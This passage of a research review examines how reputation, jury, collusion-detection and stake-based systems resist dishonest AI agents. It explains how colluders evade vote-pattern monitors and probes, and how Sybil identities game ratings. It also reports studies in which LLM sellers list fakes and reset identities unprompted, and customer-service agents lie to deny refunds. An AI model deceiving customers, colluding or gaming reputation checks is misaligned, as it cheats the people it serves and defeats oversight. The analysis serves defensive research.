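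These results did not hold against an organized group. When a dishonest coalition made up about half of the agents, it could take over the juries and use them to expel honest agents. False blame then became more dangerous than false praise, because each expulsion made the next one easier. Independent juries and juries of designated "police" agents resisted takeover better than juries of ordinary peers.

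A simple calculation shows why half is a critical share. Suppose the system draws jurors at random from a large group and decides by majority.

| Share of dishonest agents | Dishonest majority on a jury of 5 | Dishonest majority on a jury of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 16% | 5% |
| 50 per cent | 50% | 50% |
| 60 per cent | 68% | 79% |

Larger juries favour whichever group is in the majority, whether that is the honest agents or the hostile coalition. Even if only 30 per cent of agents are dishonest, a jury of five would have a dishonest majority about once in six cases, so an attacker that can bring repeated accusations will eventually get the jury it wants. Mathematical proofs are also a favourable case for juries, because an honest juror can check the disputed work directly. A jury deciding whether a supplier delivered cracked parts last month may have only more testimony to go on.

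### Detecting collusion from votes

A system could instead look for suspicious voting patterns. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested collusion detectors on simulated committees of three to eight agents. Each committee chose between an option that the evidence supported and a worse one that a hidden group wanted.

One detector flagged any committee in which somebody had voted for the worse option. Given a successful case of collusion and an innocent committee, it ranked the colluding committee higher 99 per cent of the time. But Mohsin and Rahman counted collusion as successful only if every colluder had voted for the worse option, so this result mostly followed from their definition of success. The detector also had to be told which option the colluders wanted, and it detected nothing before the vote.

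The detector did much worse on a second task, in which a board of agents decided whether to approve a change to a program. The colluders wanted approval, but honest boards sometimes approved changes too. With the threshold set so that 1 per cent of honest boards triggered an alarm, the detector caught 15 per cent of the collusion.

Even a false alarm rate of 1 per cent can be too high when collusion is rare. If 100 out of 10,000 boards were colluding, the detector would correctly flag 15 of them and wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 honest boards. About 87 per cent of the boards it flagged would therefore be honest.

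Votes over a longer period provide more evidence, but colluders can hide their coordinated votes among honest ones. Suppose two honest agents each vote correctly 90 per cent of the time, independently of each other. They will agree on about 82 out of 100 votes. Two equally accurate colluders that vote honestly on 95 matters and together on the five they care about will agree on about 83, a difference that chance could easily explain. Two honest copies of one model that make all the same mistakes will agree on all 100. A detector that looks for unusual agreement would therefore flag the copies but miss the colluders. Looking for agreement on wrong answers in important cases would work better, but that requires knowing the correct answers and having a long record of such cases.

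Reading the discussion is not enough to detect collusion either. Language models that judged the transcripts performed almost perfectly after the vote but only modestly better than chance before it. In 57 per cent of the attempts, no colluder had argued publicly for the worse option before the vote.

Mohsin and Rahman's most successful detectors were *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it writes. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best one caught 86 per cent of attempts to collude before the vote. However, it mainly detected that an agent had been told to collude, not that the agent had decided to obey. A probe trained to detect the decision itself caught 45 per cent. Both probes need access to the model's internals, and a purchasing agent won't have that access to a supplier's agent.

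Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt a published detector that looks for unusual internal activity in agents. It flagged 88 per cent of the agents that obeyed an instruction to collude, but also 85 per cent of those that refused. An agent that refuses to collude may be the only honest witness to the offer, and expelling every agent the detector flagged would usually remove that witness too.

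## What if an agent can drop or multiply its identities?

Expelling a dishonest agent achieves little if its owner can bring it back under a new name. People find it hard to change their identity, but a software agent's identity is often only an account or a cryptographic key, which a program can create almost instantly and for next to nothing. The owner can also make any number of copies of the agent. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) cites John Douceur's result that, under realistic assumptions, a network can't prevent Sybil attacks, in which one party uses many identities, unless a central authority vouches for identities.

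### Why honest newcomers pay for whitewashing

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much a community loses when its members can change names for free. In their model, players meet in random pairs each period and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players that cooperate earn 1 each, and two that betray each other earn 0. A player that betrays a cooperator earns 2, while its victim loses 1. Everyone can look up the past behaviour of every name. After each period, new players replace a share α of the existing ones.

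When players can't change their names, they can cooperate with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous period, and the threat of losing cooperation keeps almost everyone honest. A player who can change names freely can betray its partner and then meet the next one as a newcomer with no record of betrayal. The community could threaten to end all cooperation after a single betrayal, but then one malicious player or one mistyped key would end it for everybody.

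A better solution is to make newcomers pay dues. When a veteran with a clean record meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran betrays it with probability q. The dues have to cancel out the gain from cheating. A veteran that cheats another veteran earns 2 instead of 1, a gain of 1. With probability 1 − α it is still there in the next period and has to start again as a newcomer. That costs it 2q on average if it meets a veteran, which happens with probability 1 − α. It also loses its own chance to exploit a newcomer, which is worth αq. Together these losses come to q(2 − α), so in a large population with few mistakes, cheating doesn't pay if

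q × (1 − α) × (2 − α) ≥ 1

If a tenth of the players leave each period, q must be at least 0.58. An honest newcomer then earns −0.05 on average in its first period, when it would have earned 1 in a trusting community. Each time a veteran exploits a newcomer, the pair earns 1 in total instead of 2, so the average payoff per player falls from 1 to

1 − α / (2 − α)

This is 0.95 when α is 0.1 and 0.89 when α is 0.2. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes. Limiting newcomers to small deals at first, as in the model of Atakan and colleagues, is less efficient than letting veterans profit from newcomers, because what newcomers lose under small deals benefits nobody.

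The average loss is modest because a newcomer that stays can later collect dues from others, but an agent that exists for only one job cannot.

An entry fee would also deter whitewashing, and it would only move money from one party to another. But Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat will keep out honest players who are poor. They prefer a free identifier that each person can get only once, which requires someone to check who is asking for it.

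Many trust scores start newcomers too high to deter agents from changing identities. The Beta score starts at 0.5, so a supplier with two good orders and eight bad ones can double its score from 0.25 by changing its name. DynaTrust starts agents at 1, which would encourage such whitewashing in an open market. Buyers can protect themselves by preferring sellers they already know, as those in Kerr and Cohen's marketplace apparently did, but then honest sellers that join late will also struggle to get orders.

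### Copying the whole network

Distrust of newcomers doesn't address the case where one owner runs many identities and has them vouch for one another. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. A reputation function turns a graph of who trusts whom into a score for each agent. It is *symmetric*, by Traupman's definition, if relabelling the agents leaves the reputations unchanged, so the scores depend only on the pattern of trust. It is *Sybil-proof* if no agent can improve its standing by creating extra identities. The theorem excludes functions that give everyone the same score, which are Sybil-proof but useless.

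A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose three buyers trust supplier A and nobody trusts supplier B. B's owner copies all five agents and has the three false buyers trust the false A. The graph now has two identical halves, and swapping their names leaves it unchanged, so a symmetric function must give the false A the same score as the real one. B's owner, who had the worst supplier in the market, now also has one that ties for first place. If the owner makes nine such copies, it owns nine of the ten suppliers in first place, and a buyer that picks one of the ten at random will deal with that owner 90 per cent of the time.

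Adding up everyone's reports with equal weight is symmetric, and so is EigenTrust without its pre-trusted peers. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes AgentRank for a future web of agents. AgentRank combines an agent's usage (how often other agents call on it) with its competence (how well those agents say it performs). It is also symmetric in its default form, because every agent gets the same starting weight.

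Krishanamachari and Rajesh tested AgentRank in a simulation without language models. A clique of five to ten mediocre agents called one another repeatedly to inflate their usage. The clique's share of the total rank, across three types of task, was

- 14 to 17 per cent when the ranking used only usage,
- 11 to 12 per cent under AgentRank,
- 8 to 9 per cent when the ranking used only competence.

Adding competence to a usage ranking therefore helped, but leaving usage out would have worked better against this attack. The clique inflated only its number of calls, but its members could also have raised their competence scores by reporting invented successes. Krishanamachari and Rajesh list such reports among the threats and propose random audits to deter them.

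They also prove that a clique can capture at most a share c + (1 − c)v of usage rank, where v is the clique's share of the starting weight and c is the influence of calls relative to that starting weight. If c is 0.85 and v is 0.1, the limit is 0.865, which would still allow the clique to capture most of the usage rank. Each new identity brings its own starting weight, so an owner can raise v by creating more identities.

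### Sybil reviewers in a public registry

Agents already have a public registry in which anyone can create identities and write reviews. It follows the ERC-8004 standard and runs on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the registry's records on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from its launch in January 2026 to 13 May, and found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 reviews. On Ethereum, just 446 transactions created nearly half of the agents, and the largest created 182. Only 3 per cent of agents on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BSC and 15 per cent on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

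The registry prevents an owner from reviewing its own agent from the address that controls the agent, but the owner can use any other address. The registry doesn't require reviewers to prove that they have dealt with the agent. Its summary function takes a plain average of the scores, which have practically no upper or lower limit. The most-reviewed agent had an average of 99.9 from 1,552 reviews, and a single review of about −155,000 would bring that down to 0. Buyers can choose whose reviews to include in the average, but this helps only if they already know which reviewers to trust.

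To find Sybil reviewers, Xiong and colleagues looked at where reviewers got their money. A new address needs a little of the blockchain's currency to pay transaction fees, so somebody has to send it some. They traced each reviewer's first incoming payment to its source, then did the same for that source. They flagged reviewers that led back to the same source and recalculated the agents' scores without the flagged reviews.

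| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of reviews from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Share of rated agents left with no reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On BSC and Base, most rated agents therefore had no reputation at all apart from the flagged reviews.

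A shared source of money suggests that one party controls the reviewers, but doesn't prove it. Cryptocurrency exchanges often pay out from a single wallet, so a hundred strangers who bought their first coins at the same exchange could look like one group. A platform that pays its users' first fees would also look like a Sybil operator.

The method can also miss real Sybils. The researchers ignored first payments that came from smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) because many unrelated people may use the same contract. When they checked these payments separately, they found that one operator on Base had used a contract to fund 80 reviewers. Each reviewer gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 addresses were never active again. A careful attacker could also evade the method by funding every address from a different source.

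Most reviews on BSC also seem unlikely to have come from independent customers. Twenty reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, nearly three quarters of all reviews on that blockchain. They gave a score of exactly 70 in 73 per cent of these reviews and posted 6,295 of them within 24 hours.

The reviews look unreliable even without the evidence about funding. On each blockchain, at least 98.7 per cent of them included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8 per cent of reviewers had never made the kind of payment that agents there use to buy services. A buyer would therefore be right to ignore the registry's averages, even though some of the flagged reviewers may be innocent.

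The purpose of these reviews is less clear. Among agents that still had at least one review after the flagged ones were removed, the flagged reviews had raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BSC. Xiong and colleagues see signs of automated reviewing across many agents, but this doesn't necessarily mean that each agent's owner paid for praise.

### Trust that starts from the buyer

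The theorem of Cheng and Friedman does not rule out asymmetric reputation functions, and some of these are Sybil-proof. Such a function can measure trust from a particular agent, such as a buyer deciding whom to trust. The trust graph then works like a network of pipes, in which each link's capacity is the amount of trust one agent places in another. A supplier's score is the *maximum flow*, the most trust that can reach it from the buyer without exceeding the capacity of any link.

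Suppose the purchasing agent trusts buyer X with 5 units and buyer Y with 3. X trusts an honest supplier with 4 units. Y trusts the same supplier with 2 and a stranger with 1. The stranger belongs to a dishonest supplier, whose owner creates 1,000 false buyers. The stranger trusts each false buyer with 100 units, and each false buyer trusts the dishonest supplier with 100.

| Supplier | Buyers that vouch for it directly | Maximum flow from the purchasing agent |
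|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Dishonest | 1,000 | 1 |

All the trust that reaches the dishonest supplier has to pass through Y's link to the stranger, which can carry only 1 unit. Creating another million buyers behind that link would not let more trust through. Copying the whole network wouldn't help the supplier either, because no link leads from the purchasing agent into the copy.

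EigenTrust also has a trusted starting point when it uses pre-trusted peers, but Prost classes it as not Sybil-proof. A clique in EigenTrust can multiply its trust by passing it around among its members, whereas sending flow in a circle does not increase a maximum flow.

The owner of the dishonest supplier can still do some damage. Because the system calculates each supplier's flow separately, the owner could register 1,000 suppliers behind the stranger, each with a score of 1, and crowd honest suppliers with equally low scores out of the list. The owner can also try to win more trust from honest agents like Y, whose judgement is now the system's weak point.

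### Anduin: ratings from payments

A system that uses maximum flow needs a measure of trust that is hard to fake. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses payments. Its data cover 66 million payments made through x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for an online service as part of its request. The payments ran from 23 March to 26 August 2026 and totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

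Anduin looks for other customers of the providers that a buyer already uses, and then for new providers that those customers have paid. The capacity of each link is the amount paid. Suppose a buyer has paid a translation service $4. Another customer has paid that service and a new provider $8 each, and a second customer has paid them $1 each. The maximum flow from the buyer to the new provider is $4, because the buyer's own $4 payment limits it.

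This limit gives many providers the same score, so Ramji and colleagues also tried two looser rules. *Summed flow* calculates the flow through each customer separately and adds the results, which gives 4 + 1 = 5 here. *Amplified flow* multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of customers that connect the buyer to the new provider, so the limit and the score are both 8.

An attacker can create any number of false customers and have them pay its own provider, because the money comes back to it. But a false customer counts only if it has also paid a provider that the buyer already uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues proved that under all three rules, an attacker that spends m dollars on those payments can't get a score above m, however many identities it has.

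They tested the rules on 813 buyers that tried a new provider within 30 days of the date the ratings were based on. The table shows how often each rule had ranked that provider first. It also shows how much an attacker would have to spend to rank its own provider first, or in the top 25, for all 813 buyers.

| Rating rule | Chosen provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of the top 25 |
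|---|---|---|---|
| Overall usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Spending by customers in common | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of customers in common | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Amplified flow predicted the buyers' choices almost as well as counting customers in common, and it made first place 23 times as expensive for an attacker to reach. Overall usage looks even safer, but only because the most popular provider has such a long lead, and an attacker could still reach the top ten for $848.

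The $8,259 cost of the most ambitious attack under the most resistant of the three rules is 20 per cent of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. A place in the top 25 for all of them would cost 1.3 per cent of their spending, and first place with the largest buyer alone would cost $291, or 2.3 per cent of that buyer's spending. An attack is profitable if the buyers then spend more on a worthless service than the attack cost. An attacker that needs the known providers' services anyway gets the trust at no extra cost.

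The proof also assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already uses. If it owns one, its false customers can pay that provider, and the attack costs only transaction fees. An attacker could get into this position by selling one cheap service honestly. Ramji and colleagues also assume that no honest customer has paid the provider the attacker wants to promote. A provider that serves customers well for a while and then starts cheating would keep the trust from those earlier payments until they were too old to count.

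A payment from a defrauded customer raises a provider's Anduin score as much as one from a satisfied customer. The test measured whether a rating predicted which provider a buyer would choose, not whether that provider did good work. Anduin's scores are therefore better evidence that a provider has real customers than that it is reliable.

### Who gets no rating

A buyer that has never paid anyone has no starting point, so Anduin can't rate any provider for it. One payment is enough to start, but the list of providers within reach may be short. Ramji and colleagues included only providers with at least two paying customers. With 90 days of payments, the provider that a buyer went on to choose was on its list 90.7 per cent of the time, compared with 70.5 per cent with 15 days. A system that discards old payments quickly, to limit the damage from providers that turn bad, therefore leaves more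 providers without a rating.

These figures may also be better than most buyers could expect. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following 30 days, and the test covered the 813 of those that tried an established provider for the first time. Ratings from a buyer's own history are least useful to agents that make a few purchases and disappear.

New providers are worse off. An honest newcomer has no score, like a Sybil that has spent nothing, until a customer with the right connections tries it. Under the amplified rule, it could buy its way onto the lists as an attacker would, by paying the providers that its future customers use. A place in the top 25 would cost it an average of 68 cents per buyer. This payment works like the entry fee that Friedman and Resnick analysed. Many honest newcomers could afford 68 cents per buyer, but so could a fraudster that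 expects to take a dollar from each one.

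## Do agents exploit trust systems unprompted, and can penalties stop them?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers scripted the hostile agents or told them to deceive. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents will exploit a reputation system without such instructions. Its simulated marketplace, TruthMarketTwin, has ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In each of ten rounds, the sellers decide what to make and how to describe it, and the platform fixes the prices.

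| Product | Cost to make | Price | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Poor | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A seller earns 4 on a good product, 1 on a poor product that it describes honestly, and 6 on a fake, which is a poor product sold as a good one. A buyer gains 4 from a good product at the full price and loses 4 on a fake. Buyers learn the quality only after paying. They then give the seller a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which appears on its public record after a delay. In later rounds, a seller can wipe its record by re-entering the market.

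The prompt told sellers to maximize their profit and allowed them to advertise any quality, regardless of what they had made. The sellers therefore knew they could cheat, but nobody told them to.

### Intentions and actions

In every round, the researchers interviewed each seller about five weaknesses of reputation systems and kept the interviews out of the agents' memories. Each question offered two options, one of which exploited the weakness.

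| Weakness | Exploitative option | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| End of the market | Sell poor products in the last round, before the market closes for good | 100% |
| Re-entry | Reset the seller's identity to clear its bad reviews | 63% |
| Start of the market | Sell poor products while buyers have no record to consult | 43% |
| Value imbalance | Cut prices to gain a good reputation quickly, perhaps to exploit it later | 23% |
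| Rating delay | Act dishonestly until the bad ratings appear | 16% |

Lei and colleagues conclude that the agents exploit reputation systems unprompted and concentrate on the weaknesses where they risk least. The interviews are weak evidence for this because the questions suggested the exploits. The last-round question was hypothetical. The re-entry question described the seller as having many bad reviews because of past fraud. The value-imbalance question offered a price cut, which sellers in this market couldn't make and many honest shops use to attract customers. The wording may also have affected the ranking, since the least popular option was the only one that included the word "dishonestly".

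The sellers' actions are better evidence. They re-entered the market an average of 10.6 times per run, out of 100 decisions. Fakes made up 26 per cent of the products listed in one set of results and 13 per cent in another. The sellers' reasoning for these listings dealt with deception much more often in the last three rounds, which fits the interview answers about the end of the market.

Even so, the sellers cheated far less than was profitable. The buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, so a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. With a budget of 18 per round, a seller could earn 54 by making nine fakes, but only 17 by making four good products and one honestly described poor one. The sellers may not have realized that ratings didn't affect sales, because the prompt said that a higher rating might attract more buyers. The experiment shows that GPT-4o agents sometimes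 cheat without being told to, but it can't show how well ratings would restrain them in a market where buyers avoid sellers with bad records.

### Staking money on a claim

In a second version of the market, sellers can attach a *warrant* to a product by staking 8 on a claim that its quality is good. A buyer that receives a poor product can pay 1 to challenge the claim, and receives the stake if the product doesn't match its description.

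Let q be the probability that a buyer successfully challenges a fake, and E the stake. An honest sale of a good product earns the price minus the cost of a good product. A fake with a warrant earns the price minus the cost of a poor product, minus an expected loss of qE. The price is the same in both cases, so cheating doesn't pay if

q × E > cost of a good product − cost of a poor one

Here the stake is 8 and the saving is 2, so q must exceed 1/4. If q is 0.1, a fake earns 6 − 0.8 = 5.2 on average, which is more than the 4 from an honest sale. If q is 0.5, it earns only 2. A buyer that has received a fake gains 8 − 1 = 7 by challenging. An unsure buyer should challenge if it thinks the probability of a fake is above 1/8.

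This condition compares single sales, but fakes are also cheaper to make, so a seller with a fixed budget can sell more of them. Nine fakes with warrants earn 9 × (6 − 8q), which is less than the 17 from honest trade only if q exceeds 0.51. The threshold is about twice as high when a cheating seller can sell everything it makes.

Warrants are also voluntary, so a seller can leave them off its fakes and keep the full 6. They deter cheating only if buyers disbelieve claims of good quality that come without one. Honest sellers then have good reason to offer warrants, since they get their stakes back, and buyers can treat a missing warrant as a warning.

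### What the warrants changed

The researchers also put sellers under financial pressure by posting a message in a channel where the sellers could talk to one another. One message announced higher platform fees, another described a price war, and a third warned of an $8,400 loan payment due in seven days. None changed the costs or prices in the market. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Pressure on sellers | Fakes sold, ratings only | Fakes sold, with warrants | Buyers' total gain, ratings only | Buyers' total gain, with warrants |
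|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 14.0 | 776 | 1,485 |
| Platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 | 1,432 | 1,584 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 | 1,351 | 1,450 |
| Loan payment | 9.6 | 1.0 | 1,447 | 1,565 |

Without pressure, warrants cut fakes by about 70 per cent and nearly doubled the buyers' gain. Sellers' profits also rose, from 1,234 to 1,625, because they made many more good products. Warrants helped under pressure too, although in the price war the fall in fakes was much smaller than the variation between runs. The sellers in the first row had no communication channel, so the low numbers of fakes in the last three rows don't mean that pressure makes sellers more honest.

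The totals show no sign that any seller lost a stake. In the first row, the 14 fakes sold with warrants available earned the sellers 84, which is the full 6 each, and cost the buyers the full 4 each. The other rows work out the same way. Either the sellers left their fakes unwarranted, the buyers didn't challenge them, or the totals leave out the stakes.

The incentives alone can't explain the fall in cheating, because fakes without warrants still sold. The warrants seem to have changed how the sellers thought about the task. Lei and colleagues found that sellers in this version reasoned more about quality and truthful marketing. They also cite an earlier experiment in which warrants reduced cheating by language-model sellers dealing with human buyers. But a seller that noticed it could still sell fakes without warrants could have kept cheating at no risk.

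### Newer models with a reason to lie

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) covers 18 models, all newer than GPT-4o, in a different setting. Each model works as a customer-service agent for a firm that would rather not give customers what it owes them, such as a refund to their card. The researchers first ask the model, with no customer present, what the customer is entitled to. They count only cases where it answers correctly, so a later denial is a lie rather than a mistake.

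The agent then receives a private note about the firm's interests. According to the note in the refund case, cash refunds will count against the agent's record, and the agent is to avoid one "by any means available to you in the conversation". This instruction comes close to permitting lying, though it doesn't mention it.

With the incentive, the agents made false claims in 24 to 25 per cent of conversations on average. Without it, no model with a reported figure exceeded 2.1 per cent. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never lied under the incentive and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 53 per cent of conversations. Newer models weren't always more honest. Gemini 3.5 Flash lied in 36 to 39 per cent of conversations, compared with 9 to 16 per cent for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

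These figures include conversations in which the agent invented fees or deadlines but did at some point mention what the customer was owed. Without those conversations, the average for the 15 models with surviving transcripts falls from 21.9 to 14.7 per cent. Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples in which the customer got what it was owed reduced the model's rate of lying in test conversations from 51 to 40 per cent.

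The customer is another agent, whose trust t, between 0 and 1, affects how readily it checks claims against the firm's written policy. When the customer catches a lie, t falls by 0.10 + 0.45t, so one caught lie lowers it from 0.85 to 0.37. To win that trust back, the agent that lied would have to tell the customer truthfully, in ten conversations in a row, what the customer was owed. A lie the customer doesn't notice raises t by 0.01.

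The customer's initial trust barely affected how often the agents lied, but it strongly affected how often their lies succeeded. Among the 11 models that lied most, the share of conversations with a lie stayed near 38 per cent. The share of lies that succeeded rose from 18 per cent with a distrustful customer to 58 per cent with a trusting one. A trusting customer was therefore cheated in about 22 per cent of conversations and a distrustful one in about 7 per cent. The agents couldn't see the trust value, so these results don't show whether they would lie more to a customer they knew to be trusting.

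### Paying for honest reports that nobody can check

The written policy settles every dispute in this benchmark, so a warrant could work there. For other services, such as business advice, the buyers' own impressions may be the only evidence of quality. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposes *peer prediction* for such cases, which pays each witness according to how well its report predicts another witness's report.

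Paying witnesses only for agreeing with each other would not make them report honestly. In the paper's example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low type. Buyers have a good experience 85 per cent of the time with the high type and 45 per cent of the time with the low type. By Bayes' rule, after a good experience, a buyer should put the probability that the next buyer also has one at 0.712. After a bad experience, that probability is still 0.536. A witness that earns money only by agreeing with the next one should therefore report "good" even when its own experience was bad.

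Peer prediction instead treats each report as a forecast. A report of "good" counts as a forecast that the next witness will report "good" with a probability of 0.712, and a report of "bad" lowers this to 0.536. The payment is

a + b × ln(probability that the forecast gave to the other witness's actual report)

where a and b are constants. If a is 0 and b is 1, a witness that has had a bad experience can expect

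honest report: 0.536 × ln 0.536 + 0.464 × ln 0.464 = −0.69

false report: 0.536 × ln 0.712 + 0.464 × ln 0.288 = −0.76

The witness earns more by reporting honestly, even though the other witness will probably disagree, because the forecast then matches what the witness believes. The operator can raise *a* until every payment is positive, and raise *b* to outweigh a bribe. In this example, *b* would have to be about 15 to outweigh a bribe of 1 for false praise.

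The method assumes that the other witness is honest, that the operator knows the probabilities and that quality is the same for every buyer. Miller and colleagues warn that a seller that varies its quality strategically could break the link between one buyer's experience and the next. A hostile seller could do this by serving some buyers well and others badly. If witnesses run on the same language model, the system will also pay them for any mistakes they share.

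### Witnesses that lie together

Honest reporting is stable under peer prediction, since no witness gains by lying while the others are honest. But always reporting "good" is also stable, and it pays each witness more (ln 0.712 = −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 for honest reporting). The payments meant to produce honest reports therefore give witnesses a reason to agree to report "good" whatever they observed.

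*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) describes a method that removes this reward for unanimity. It needs at least four witnesses and pays for a report when all but one of the other witnesses agree with it. Honest reports often include an exception because even a good supplier occasionally disappoints someone, while witnesses that always give the same answer never include one. A witness that contradicts an otherwise unanimous group earns a small reward, which makes the unanimous lie unstable.

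In one example, a plumber is good with a probability of 0.8. Good plumbers satisfy 90 per cent of customers and bad ones 15 per cent. With four witnesses, the method's conditions imply that a witness is paid only when exactly two of the other three give the same report, receiving about 6.29 for a positive report and 12.37 for a negative one. An honest witness earns about 1.82 per report on average, but receives nothing when all four agree, which happens about 63 per cent of the time.

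The method fails if the witnesses can agree to give different reports and share the money. Suppose three report bad work and the fourth reports good work, whatever the plumber did. The three receive 12.37 each, or about 37 in total, while four honest witnesses would expect about 7.3 between them. A single owner with four identities could do the same without having to share the money. Jurca and Faltings acknowledge that no payment scheme can prevent collusion if all the witnesses collude and can compensate one another. They get positive results only by restricting the colluders, such as by assuming that some witnesses stay honest or that all the colluders follow the same rule.

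### What a penalty needs

A penalty can deter an agent only if the agent has something to lose, someone can verify the breach, and the agent can't escape by changing its identity. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system designed to meet all three conditions. Each agent has a certified identity, signs records of its actions and deposits a stake, which a blockchain program confiscates after a verified violation. A signature proves who submitted a record but not that the record is true. Hu and colleagues tested how well the system detects attacks and how quickly it records the results, but they didn't test whether the penalties deter agents.

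Verification has to distinguish cheats from honest agents. If honest sellers also lose their stakes with probability f, the condition for deterrence becomes

(q − f) × E > cost saved by cheating

Suppose a jury convicts 30 per cent of cheats and 5 per cent of honest sellers. With a stake of 8, cheating raises a seller's expected loss by 0.25 × 8 = 2, which only matches what a seller saves by cheating in TruthMarketTwin. Honest sellers lose 0.40 per sale on average. If the jury convicts both groups equally often, no stake is large enough to deter cheating.

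A larger stake can make up for rare detection, but like a high entry fee, it also excludes honest sellers with little money. If buyers can prove only one fake in 20, the stake on an 8-dollar product has to exceed 40 dollars to outweigh the 2 dollars a seller saves by supplying a fake.

The stake partly prevents whitewashing, because the seller hands over the money before the sale and can't recover it by changing its name. But the platform must hold the stake until the buyer has had time to find the fault. If it returns the money after a week and the parts crack after a month, the seller can lose only its reputation, which it can abandon.

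These calculations also assume that a cheat gains only what it saves on production. If a competitor pays a supplier 1,000 to deliver cracked parts, a stake of 8 won't deter the supplier even if detection is certain.

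## What can be guaranteed against an adversary who knows the rule?

To set a penalty that deters a hostile agent, a buyer has to know what the agent stands to gain, and buyers usually don't. Several mathematical results put a limit on the harm hostile agents can cause without requiring this knowledge, even if those agents know the rule and everyone's current score. But each result covers only one kind of harm, and only under certain conditions.

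### Following the best adviser

Suppose the purchasing agent has to answer a long series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a shipment will arrive on time. It has eight advisers and doesn't know which of them are honest. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, propose a simple rule for this situation. Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, presents it in this form:

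1. Every adviser starts with a weight of 1.
2. The agent gives the answer that has more total weight behind it.
3. Once the outcome is known, the agent halves the weight of every adviser that was wrong.

If there are n advisers and the best of them makes m mistakes, the number of mistakes the agent makes, M, is at most

2.41 × (m + log₂ n)

With eight advisers and m = 5, the bound is 2.41 × (5 + 3) = 19.3, so the agent makes at most 19 mistakes however many questions it answers, whereas a simple majority vote could be wrong every time.

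The proof tracks the total weight of all the advisers, which starts at n. Whenever the agent makes a mistake, advisers with at least half of the total weight were wrong. They lose half their weight, so the total falls by at least a quarter. After M mistakes, it is at most n × (3/4)ᴹ. The best adviser still has a weight of (1/2)ᵐ, and the total can't be less than that:

(1/2)ᵐ ≤ n × (3/4)ᴹ

Solving this for M gives the bound, in which 2.41 is 1/log₂(4/3).

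The proof doesn't depend on why the advisers are wrong. Seven of the eight could coordinate their lies, and the limit would still be 19. Extra identities don't help an attacker much either, because with a million advisers the limit is only 60. However, these limits hold only if all the identities are there from the start. If an adviser that had lied could return under a new name with a weight of 1, it would outvote an honest adviser whose five mistakes had reduced its weight to 1/32, and it could do this again after every lie.

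Hostile advisers that know the weights can lie exactly when their lies will tip the vote. *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) notes that no deterministic rule can guarantee fewer than twice the best adviser's mistakes. The agent can do better by following one adviser drawn at random, with probability proportional to weight. When the advisers that are wrong have just over half the weight, the agent errs about half the time instead of always. Its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39m + 2 ln n, which is about 11 in the example. This bound holds even if the hostile advisers know the weights, as long as they cannot predict the draw.

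Advisers can also turn bad after a long period of good advice. Suppose one adviser answers 1,000 questions correctly while the best of the others makes 40 mistakes. If the first adviser then starts to lie, it can mislead the agent about 40 times before its weight falls to that of the second. Littlestone and Warmuth limit this damage with a variant that never lets a weight fall below a threshold. Each time a different adviser becomes the best, the bound on the agent's mistakes grows by an amount proportional to log n, plus a multiple of the new adviser's mistakes.

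### What the bound leaves out

The guarantee requires someone to reveal the correct answer after each question, and it weakens as the best adviser makes more mistakes. If the best of eight advisers is wrong on 400 of 1,000 questions, the guarantee allows up to 971 mistakes, which is almost no protection.

The rule also counts all mistakes equally, so hostile advisers could exploit value imbalance and lie only about the most expensive orders. The agent can reduce weights in proportion to the money lost, but this solves only part of the problem. If it halves an adviser's weight for the largest possible loss and lowers it less for smaller ones, the expected loss under the randomized rule is at most

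1.39 × (best adviser's loss) + 2 ln n × (largest possible loss on one question)

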